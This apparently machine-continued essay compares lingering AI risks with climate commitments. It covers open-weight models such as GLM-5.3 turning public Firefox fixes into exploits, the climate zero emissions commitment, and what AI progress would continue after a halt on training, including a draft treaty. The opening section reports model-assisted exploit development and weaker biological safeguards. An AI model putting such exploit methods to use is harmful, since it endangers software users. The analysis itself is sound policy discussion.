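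Mythos Preview was a real test of this idea. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start over attackers, which ended when GLM-5.3 arrived. The number of flaws fixed would be stronger evidence than the number found, and some of the 10,000 would have been found anyway. Still, the defenders had a better tool than the attackers for several months, and they used it.

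Computer viruses are an encouraging precedent. Nobody can recall a virus either, because its code survives on infected machines and in private collections, and anyone who has it can release it again. Yet decades of viruses have not brought down the internet. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm used a flaw in Windows to spread to more than 200,000 computers, and it disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier. Copies of WannaCry still exist, but they can't use that flaw on an updated machine.

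The analogy with old computer viruses is incomplete by Bartha's standard. Those viruses fade because engineers can fix the particular flaws each one depends on, but a model can look for new flaws. The precedent applies only if a given model eventually runs out of flaws it can find. That could happen, because defenders can run the same model on their own software and fix what it finds.

Someone could test whether defence wears down the danger from a released model by checking whether GLM-5.3 finds fewer usable flaws in each new version of the same program. A falling count would give the model something like an atmospheric lifetime, while a steady count would mean that programmers introduce new flaws as fast as they fix old ones, much as steady emissions maintain the stock of a gas. Machines that never receive updates would remain exposed either way, like old refrigerators that still hold CFCs.

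Early results show that the defence will be demanding. Anyone can read the security fixes Mozilla publishes for its Firefox browser, but users remain exposed until the updates reach them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to work out attacks from such fixes. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took twelve hours. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000 for the first one.

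The same experiments also produced some good news for defenders. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them too. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Mozilla and Google already issue updates every week, but the team suspects that this is too slow. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

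Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the fears were exaggerated. He wrote that if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. A run of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", came after he wrote this.

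In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps the earlier view, but admits to being nervous about it and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. In the Firefox attack, for instance, the criminal still has to get people to visit the website.

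The disagreement is partly about what counts as a disaster. Black October and the Firefox experiments show that software was still not secure after a few months of early access, but neither shows that critical infrastructure is about to collapse.

### Where preparation takes longer than the delay

A buffer is long enough if defenders can finish preparing before the ability spreads. If open-weight models are six months behind and the necessary defences take two years to build, people are exposed for eighteen months. If the defences take three months, people may not be exposed. Defenders can't start preparing until they learn about the ability, so they have less time if the leading laboratories keep it secret.

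Flaws in widely used, regularly updated software fit the optimistic case best. A company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of computers within days, at almost no cost per machine.

Nobody can update human bodies that way. The first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, reached the public about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. That is longer than any lag in the table above, and the vaccine developers knew which virus they were fighting. The warning time also doesn't seem to be longer for biology than for hacking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both kinds of task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological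 questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. Most of this estimate comes from a small chance of a very large number of deaths. The essay puts COVID-19's toll at about 30 million deaths and guesses that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require an increase of about 0.3%.

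The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack with even slight competence. One reader objected that terrorists have rarely carried out the most damaging attacks already available to them. That is a fair reason to lower the estimate, but it doesn't refute it, because the estimate requires only an occasional attempt.

Experience so far is little help in judging the risk. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that no one had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned against taking this as evidence of safety. That caution is plainly right for a risk of 0.3% a year, because even if the risk were real, there would be about a 97% chance of a decade without such a pandemic. A quiet year would be much more informative in cybersecurity, where attacks are common.

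The essay still doesn't campaign against releasing these models. It argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to control much more powerful systems, and that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and got most of what they needed from small ones. If so, developers could keep much of the research benefit by releasing only models too weak to help with weapons.

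Defenders can prepare in biology too, but much of that work has to happen away from the model. An attacker needs physical materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence. The essay's author thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs with known methods, though not from later models that help design new weapons. Screening works whichever model an attacker has used and however many copies of it exist.

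## How much warming continues after emissions stop?

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, the planet's temperature would probably change little over the next fifty years. It would then stay close to its peak for about a thousand years. Many people believe instead that past emissions have already made substantial further warming unavoidable, a belief that comes largely from a definition the IPCC used in 2007.

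### Two definitions of committed warming

The IPCC's 2007 report defined committed warming as the warming still to come if the make-up of the atmosphere stays fixed. Climate scientists call this the constant-composition commitment. Dessler, in *Stop emissions, stop warming*, compares it to a hot tub full of cold water, which takes a long time to reach the temperature set on the thermostat. The ocean takes far longer because there is so much more water to heat. Meehl, Washington and colleagues, in *How much more global warming and sea level rise?*, used two climate models to simulate what would have happened if concentrations had stopped rising in 2000. In the simulations, the planet still warmed by about another half degree by 2100.

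But concentrations stay level only if people keep emitting, so most of that extra half a degree comes from future emissions. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a "widespread misunderstanding" that it came from past emissions.

The definition made sense at the time because the United Nations climate convention of 1992 had set the goal of stabilising concentrations, and it was natural to ask what would happen if governments succeeded. Matthews and Caldeira (2007), in *Stabilizing climate requires zero emissions*, objected that a stable climate needs falling concentrations, not steady ones. A year later they showed that a single release of carbon raises the temperature by an amount that stays roughly constant for several centuries. If each tonne causes lasting warming, the temperature stops rising only when emissions stop, which is the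 reasoning behind "net zero" targets.

The older idea has been repeated without its assumption that atmospheric concentrations stay steady. *Climate Models Show That Sea Level Rise from Thermal Expansion Is Inevitable*, a news item from the American supercomputing centre NERSC, refers to the "inevitability" of the changes that Meehl's team found, although the models assumed steady concentrations. *Global warming continues long after emissions end*, a USC web page, still describes "pipeline warming" as the warming that would follow if the world switched to clean energy overnight. Such a switch would bring emissions close to zero, and the best estimate of further warming in that case is about zero.

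### Why the two effects nearly cancel

After emissions stop, the ocean's slow warming pushes the surface temperature up and the falling concentration of carbon dioxide pushes it down. A simple equation for the planet's heat shows how they combine:

λT = F − εN

T is the warming so far. F is the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre, and N is the heat flowing into the ocean. λ (lambda) is the extra heat the planet sends back to space for each degree it warms. ε (epsilon) corrects for where heat enters the ocean, because heat that enters near the poles cools the surface more than heat that enters in the tropics.

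Suppose, for illustration, that F is 2.4, εN is 0.6 and λ is 1.2. The warming so far is then (2.4 − 0.6) ÷ 1.2, or 1.5°C.

- **Concentrations stay fixed.** F stays at 2.4. The deep ocean gradually warms up and stops drawing heat from the surface, so N falls to zero and the warming reaches 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or 2°C.
- **Emissions stop.** N still falls to zero, but F falls as well, because the oceans and plants go on absorbing carbon dioxide. If F drops to 1.8 by the time N reaches zero, the warming is still 1.5°C. By the standard formula for carbon dioxide's effect, that drop means a fall in concentration from about 445 to 398 parts per million.

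The second case depends on the two changes being about the same size and happening at about the same speed. The planet would keep warming for centuries if the sinks absorbed carbon very slowly, and would cool if they absorbed it very quickly. Dessler cites Ricke and Caldeira's calculation that the warming from a single release of carbon dioxide peaks after about ten years and then declines very slowly.

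In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model to ten large climate models. They estimate that fifty years after emissions stop, delayed ocean warming has added 0.22°C on average and the fall in carbon dioxide has taken away 0.23°C.

Nobody has shown that the cancellation has to happen. One explanation is that the same slow mixing of the deep ocean carries both heat and carbon downwards. This explanation works fairly well over many centuries. But MacDougall and colleagues found that over fifty years, the ocean took up too little carbon to offset the delayed warming in any of the models they analysed, so forests and soils had to make up the difference. Models disagree a good deal about forests and soils, and many leave out the carbon in permafrost. Sanderson and colleagues also found almost no correlation across fitted models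 between the amount of delayed warming and the strength of the carbon sinks.

### What the models show

The main test was an experiment that MacDougall and colleagues ran on eighteen climate models. Carbon dioxide in each model rose by 1% a year until total simulated emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, more than people have emitted so far. Emissions then dropped immediately to zero, and the researchers let the simulated oceans and plants respond. They averaged the temperature over years 40 to 59 after the stop to smooth out natural variation.

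By then the concentration of carbon dioxide had fallen in every model, by 76 parts per million on average. The temperature had fallen by 0.07°C on average, but individual models ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. Nine of the models ran for longer than 150 years. In seven of those, the temperature was slowly falling by the end, in one it stayed near its level when emissions stopped, and in one it kept rising slowly.

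Many of the models also ran the experiment with smaller or larger totals:

| Carbon emitted before the stop (billion tonnes) | Average change after 50 years | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | −0.03°C | −0.31 to +0.30°C |
| 1,000 | −0.07°C | −0.36 to +0.29°C |
| 2,000 | +0.10°C | −0.40 to +0.52°C |

Different sets of models ran each version, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the commitment grows with warming. In its preliminary results, the commitment stays near zero up to about 2°C of warming. Above that, in most models, warming continues after emissions stop. If these results hold up, "warming stops when emissions stop" is a safe rule only when emissions end fairly soon.

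The 2020 design probably exaggerated the warming or cooling after emissions stop. When concentrations rise by 1% a year, emissions have to keep growing, and most models were emitting 16 to 22 billion tonnes of carbon a year by the end. Real emissions are about 11 billion tonnes a year and have been fairly flat since 2012. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a steady 10 billion tonnes a year for a century, which gives the oceans and plants more time to keep up. The warming or cooling fifty years after the stop was about 30% smaller on average.

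Models still disagree. In the 2026 analysis of those runs, eight of the ten models showed slight cooling over fifty years and two showed warming, with a range from −0.19 to +0.33°C. After a hundred years, the largest warming was 0.58°C. These differences matter for policy because, by the IPCC's best estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 1.65°C, so an unexpected 0.1°C of warming is equivalent to about five and a half years of emissions at the 2023 rate. Frontiers in Science's *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* warns that climate policies currently overlook the possibility of significant further warming. That criticism seems fair, since people can easily mistake a best estimate of zero for a guarantee of no further warming.

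All these experiments stop only carbon dioxide emissions. Burning fossil fuels also releases fine particles called aerosols, which reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. If people stopped emitting everything at once, the particles would wash out within weeks and the planet would warm for a while, then cool gradually as methane and other shorter-lived gases declined. The result would be different if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide but kept emitting methane. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026), which extends emission scenarios to 2300, projects a slight decline in temperature after net zero, but cautions that the answer could depend heavily on the model if people are still emitting other gases.

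### Stopping the warming does not undo it

Unlike a CFC, carbon dioxide has several lifetimes, because it drains into different places at different speeds. Climate modellers write the fraction of a release still in the air after t years as:

fraction left = f∞ + f₁e^(−t/τ₁) + f₂e^(−t/τ₂) + f₃e^(−t/τ₃)

Each f is a share of the release, and each τ is that share's lifetime. In the model that Sanderson and colleagues used in 2026, the fastest share dissolves into the ocean surface over roughly 3 to 15 years. The next goes into plants and the upper ocean over 15 to 60 years, and a third sinks into the deep ocean over 100 to 400 years. The remainder, f∞, typically 15 to 30%, stays in the air throughout the period the model is meant to cover. Over many thousands of years, reactions with rocks and sediments could remove that too.

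*Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon, Plattner and colleagues, 2009) estimates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air over the thousand years after emissions stop. While emissions are growing, about half of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air. A thousand years after emissions stop, about 20% of all the carbon dioxide emitted is still there. The concentration therefore keeps about 40% (20 ÷ 50) of its peak rise. If it climbed from its pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 800, it would eventually settle at around 500.

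In their simulations, the temperature stayed within about half a degree of its peak until the year 3000. Changes in rainfall last as long as the warmth does. If carbon dioxide peaked at 450 parts per million, not far above today's level, dry-season rainfall would fall by around 8 to 10% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. Rainfall fell temporarily by about 10% in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, but these reductions would last for centuries.

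Sea level keeps rising for centuries after the surface stops warming, because the deep ocean goes on absorbing heat and water expands as it warms. Solomon and colleagues estimated that expansion alone would eventually raise the sea by at least 0.4 to 1 metre if carbon dioxide passed 600 parts per million this century. Melting glaciers and ice sheets would add to that, perhaps by several metres. People can still affect how far the sea rises, but they can't stop it soon, so the headline about inevitable sea level rise was much closer to the truth than the claims about inevitable warming.

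Solomon and colleagues called these changes irreversible, meaning that they would last beyond the year 3000, but explicitly excluded any attempt to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The 2025 experiment included removal. Emissions in the models held steady for a century, fell to zero over the next fifty years, and then turned negative, until as much carbon dioxide was removed each year as had once been emitted. Two centuries after the cuts began, when total removals matched total emissions, the models' temperatures were between 0.7°C below and 0.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The warming itself is therefore largely reversible in principle, but only by removing carbon dioxide for a century at about the rate that fossil fuels emit it today. The ocean would still hold some of the extra carbon.

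### Emissions from machines that already exist

A third kind of commitment is economic. The owner of a new coal power station probably intends to run it for decades, and the buyer of a new petrol car will probably drive it for years. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues added up the carbon dioxide that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit if their owners used them as owners had in the past. The total was about 658 billion tonnes, which would warm the planet by about another 0.3°C at the IPCC's rate. The figure is now out of date because owners have retired some of those machines and built others.

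Those emissions are not physically inevitable. Tong's estimates ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the machines lasted and how heavily people used them. A government can reduce the total by paying owners to close their plants early, taxing the fuel or banning its use. This would be expensive, and the owners would fight it, but it would work. Governments have no such control over how the deep ocean responds. MacDougall and colleagues make the same distinction when they attribute this commitment to "socioeconomic inertia (rather than climate inertia)".

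"How much warming are we committed to?" therefore has no answer until someone says what stops:

| What people do | Further warming |
|---|---|
| Go on emitting 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year | About 1.65°C a century, for as long as they continue |
| Emit just enough to keep concentrations steady | About half a degree in a century (for a start in 2000), and more later |
| Build nothing new that burns fossil fuels, but use what exists until it wears out | About 0.3°C |
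| Emit no more carbon dioxide | About zero over fifty years, though models range from −0.36 to +0.29°C |

All four rows begin with the same past emissions, and most of the difference between them comes from what people do next.

### Hansen's point of no return

James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate research institute for three decades, is the best-known scientist to argue that the usual picture is too optimistic. *Global Warming in the Pipeline*, which he and colleagues published in 2023, estimated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by 10°C, or by 8°C after allowing for cooling by aerosols. Many readers concluded that the world was already committed to 8 to 10°C of warming.

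Dessler replies that this misreads the paper, which says that a rapid end to emissions would prevent most of that warming. The 10°C is another constant-composition figure and would take thousands of years to reach. It also assumes that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 4.8°C, which is higher than most estimates. Dessler thinks that value is unlikely, but not entirely unreasonable.

The argument for stopping emissions holds even if Hansen is right about the warming in the pipeline. Sanderson and colleagues accept recent evidence that the ocean may hold more future warming than scientists used to think. But only about 11% of that warming reaches the surface in the first fifty years, while the concentration of carbon dioxide falls. In their model, adding half a degree to the constant-composition commitment adds only about 0.05°C to the warming fifty years after emissions stop, and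 about 0.11°C after a hundred.

Hansen's more serious warning is about ice. In *Runaway Climate* (2026), he defines the point of no return as the moment when the collapse of an ice sheet becomes unavoidable. He prefers this term to "tipping point", which scientists now apply to many changes that would reverse if the planet cooled. He argues that the IPCC relies on models in which ice and oceans take thousands of years to respond, and that the danger has become "taboo" within the organisation. Hansen and colleagues concluded from ancient climates, modelling and recent observations that the ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm water towards the poles, could shut down within decades and change how fast the sea rises.

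The replies about the pipeline don't answer this, because they concern the average temperature. An ice sheet can keep melting after the temperature stops rising if that temperature is already too warm for it. Hansen argues that the climate's slow response "provides time to take preventive actions", but the essay gives no temperature or date for the point of no return, which makes the warning hard to test. The distant past is only a partial guide because, as Solomon and colleagues noted, it shows that ice sheets have raised the sea a great deal but gives little evidence of how fast they did it.

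## If AI development stopped, what would still follow?

How much more the planet warms depends on which activities people stop, and the effects still to come from AI likewise depend on what is stopped. "Stopping AI development" could mean at least three things. Companies could stop training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They could also stop all other training and all research into better training methods. Or they could go further and withdraw the models that already exist.

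| What stops | What can continue | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new frontier models | Better use of existing models, wider adoption, research into cheaper training, chip building | Decades for adoption; no natural end to the research |
| All new training, and research into training methods | Adoption of existing models, with more computing power spent on each task | Decades for adoption; a few years for today's chips, unless owners replace them |
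| Use of existing models as well | Private use of open-weight models; idle chips that someone could restart | No natural end for the copies; a few years for the chips |

Nobody has tried any of these halts, so the evidence comes from studies of the things that would carry on.

### Getting more out of existing models

A model's parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further, but people can still learn to do more with it. They can write better instructions, connect it to a web browser, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect:

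compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the technique would have needed to do equally well. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power. The gain was therefore more than 20, and teaching the model to use the tools added about 0.1% to the computing power used to train it. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and any extra training typically took less than 1% of the original computing power.

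These figures apply to particular tasks, not to general ability, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers rather than running experiments. They are also old. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but newer models already reason this way, so that gain would not be available again after a halt today.

Later studies still find gains, though uneven ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, looked at scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40%, compared with the strongest model in a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

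Another way to get more from a model is to let it work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that models could use on each attempt:

| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
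| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two computing tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where models hardly improved even though they could use 625 times as many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14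 hours.

Some of the "progress" after a halt would be ability that models already had but that nobody had spent enough on computing to reveal. Revealing it would become expensive as tasks got longer. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. Newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so a later halt would probably leave more ability untapped.

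### Cheaper training

A ban on large training runs limits computing power, but a model's ability also depends on how efficiently developers use that power. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses this estimate to calculate how long a rival would take to catch up if a leading developer paused and the rival did not. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

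The same arithmetic applies to any legal limit on the size of training runs. If research continues, the limit has to keep falling to stop the models trained under it from becoming more capable.

The eight-month rate might not continue after a halt. Researchers test new methods by training models, so they would probably find fewer improvements with less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects such a slowdown, though he also notes that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress.

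### The stock of chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles a physical stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world has AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, that estimate dates from January 2026, and the chips together need about twice as much power as New York City. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled during 2025, so the total is probably much higher by now.

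AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, but most of them are new because the stock is growing so fast. If computing power triples every year, two-thirds of it is always less than a year old. If production then stopped and every chip lasted exactly five years, about 89% of the computing power would remain after three years, 67% after four and none after five. The stock would shrink slowly at first and then collapse, whereas a gas loses the same fraction every year. Real chips fail at different ages, so the drop would be less sudden.

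New computing capacity would also keep arriving for a time, because very large data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion, which the company expects to finish in late 2029 or 2030. Meta could still cancel it. A ban on training would remove one reason to build, but companies would still want chips to serve their customers.

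Training could restart for as long as the existing chips lasted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Installed chips are like the "bank" of CFCs in old refrigerators, except that CFCs leak out by themselves and chips train nothing until someone decides to use them. Chips are also much easier to find than copies of a model, and they have fewer owners. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

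### Slow adoption

Most businesses have yet to reorganise their work around the models that already exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and the spread of those products through the economy. The last stage can take decades. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only after they had rearranged their buildings, machines and workforce around electricity.

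If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the effects of today's models have not happened yet, and a ban on training would prevent few of them. Many of those effects would be good, so "committed damage" is the wrong name for them. They are also hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions that flattering chatbots may reinforce) surprised most observers, while election manipulation, which many people had predicted, did not materialise.

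Withdrawing existing models would only partly interrupt adoption, because people would keep their copies of open-weight models. Businesses that already depended on AI would also resist the withdrawal.

### Would a pause lead to a faster jump?

A common objection to a pause is that it would create an "overhang" of unused computing power and ideas. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and abilities jump instead of growing gradually. People would then have less time to notice and fix problems.

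The size of the jump depends on what developers do when they resume. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory would catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or only return to its old rate of growth. In the second case, the pause would cause a lasting delay.

A reader's comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* assumes that each generation of Nvidia's gaming chips does four times as much as the last and that three generations arrive during a three-year pause. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times, as much computing power. But Nvidia has recently taken about two years over each generation, which would make the increase about eightfold. Even that would allow a sizeable jump, and better training methods could multiply it.

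The historical search in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no case of such a jump. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may be different because it may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. This is a fair objection, so the historical record offers only limited reassurance.

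*Against “argument from overhang risk”* observes that people draw different conclusions from the same worry. Some say that a pause would do more harm than good, and others only that it would help less than its supporters expect. If a jump in progress after the pause cancelled half the time gained, that would support the weaker conclusion, but the pause would still have gained the other half.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the overhang argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that racing ahead can also produce a jump, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover how to run thousands of faster systems on the same machines. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify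 moving quickly and then rushed to build far more hardware. Altman's inconsistency doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Their point about sudden discoveries is stronger, because it means that steady progress doesn't rule out a jump.

The size of the overhang depends on how the pause is designed. It would be largest if governments banned training but let chip production and research continue. It would be smaller if they limited all three, and they could then raise the limits in steps instead of removing them overnight. The worst case is an agreement that collapses without warning. Cooling the planet with reflective particles carries a similar known danger. If people kept emitting carbon dioxide during the spraying and then abruptly stopped spraying, much of the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within a few years.

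### A draft treaty that covers chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the text of a possible halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts most of the things that could carry over:

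| What could carry over | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Training of new models | Bans runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval above 10²² |
| Further training of existing models | Bans runs above 10²³ operations |
| Installed chips | Moves clusters larger than 16 H100 equivalents into monitored sites within 120 days |
| New chips | Tracks them from the factory and allows a cap on yearly production |
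| Better training methods and chip designs | Prohibits or monitors the research |
| Use of existing models | Allows it |

The chip rules make the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a thousandth of the chip stock Epoch AI estimated in January would take about 19 hours. Inspectors therefore can't rely on noticing a banned run while it is under way, and have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

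The research ban exists because the training limits would otherwise erode. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one from a 10²⁴ run today.

The draft would leave room for many of the improvements surveyed by Davidson and colleagues that take little computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Extra training that used 1% as many operations would need approval but would fall below the ban, and extra training that used 0.1% would not need approval. The draft is less clear about improvements that involve no training. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting, but the commentary says the research ban would need to cover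 advances in the algorithms for running those models.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because nobody could stop the use of those with open weights. They also judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If models became able to do that, they write, a halt would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. That judgement is now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

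The drafters also considered destroying the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but it could move quickly if the chips were still there. The drafters chose monitoring because the chips do useful work, so the draft deliberately leaves a large stock of them.

The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Carlsmith thinks a government could deter forbidden research at home but would struggle to verify that a rival had no secret project, and that the surveillance needed to be sure would be "extremely scary". Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but has serious doubts about whether it could do so for decades. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades if necessary, so these doubts matter a good deal to their plan.

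### Closer to power stations than to the ocean

The ocean will keep absorbing heat after emissions stop, without any further human action. Hardly anything in AI would continue that way, because someone has to build a better scaffold, start a training run or reorganise an office. A closer comparison is the emissions that Tong and colleagues expected from existing power stations and cars, which governments could still cut. Governments could also pay or order the owners of large data centres to stop.

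The comparison with power stations fails in two ways. An open-weight model has no single owner whom a government could pay to shut it down. Engineers also know roughly how much carbon dioxide a power station can emit, but nobody knows everything that people could learn to do with an existing model.

Researchers could measure part of that unknown by copying the climate experiments that set emissions to zero. They would keep one model unchanged and test it every year with the best scaffolds and prompts available at the time, once on a fixed budget and once on a much larger one. If the fixed-budget score levelled off within a year or two, the model would soon nearly stop improving after a ban on training, except through more spending on computing power. If the score kept climbing, the model would still improve a good deal after a ban.

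## When is crossing a climate threshold irreversible?

If the Greenland ice sheet melted away, it would not fully regrow until the planet was almost as cool as before the industrial era. But Arctic summer sea ice could return within about a decade if the planet were cooling. Climate scientists once listed both as possible tipping points, so a change described that way is not necessarily permanent.

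### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

The term "tipping point" comes from sociology. In the 1950s Morton Grodzins described American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from mostly white to mostly black once the share of non-white residents passed some level. Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* made the phrase popular in 2000. Climate scientists had talked of "climate surprises". The researcher David Armstrong McKay recalls in *‘Metaphors can grow legs’*, an interview with McKenzie (2025), that they started to pick up the new phrase around 2004 or 2005. By July 2006 it was so common that *Runaway tipping points of no return* (2006), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, joked that its use had itself crossed a threshold.

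Around 2006, people used the phrase "tipping point" loosely. Early that year, James Hansen said that only about ten years remained for serious action, and called this a tipping point. RealClimate explained that he meant governments had to start changing course within that time to avoid dangerous warming, because emissions were growing and power stations last for decades. He did not expect an irreversible change in the climate within ten years. Such a deadline for action could exist even if no part of the climate had a threshold.

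In 2008 Tim Lenton and colleagues made "tipping point" a technical term. They defined it as a critical value of some control, such as the global temperature, at which a tiny further change makes a qualitative difference to a system's future. They applied the term to parts of the Earth system at least roughly 1,000 kilometres across, which they called "tipping elements", and listed nine. Most of the changes they had in mind were irreversible, but their definition allowed for reversible ones.

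Scientists still define "tipping point" in different ways. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, require a change that sustains itself beyond a warming threshold and has substantial effects. The change can be slow, and it can be reversible. The climate scientist Thomas Stocker, whom McKenzie (2025) quotes in the introduction to a magazine issue on tipping points, requires a system with more than one stable state. The difference matters because a second stable state is usually what makes a change hard to undo.

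### A system with two stable states

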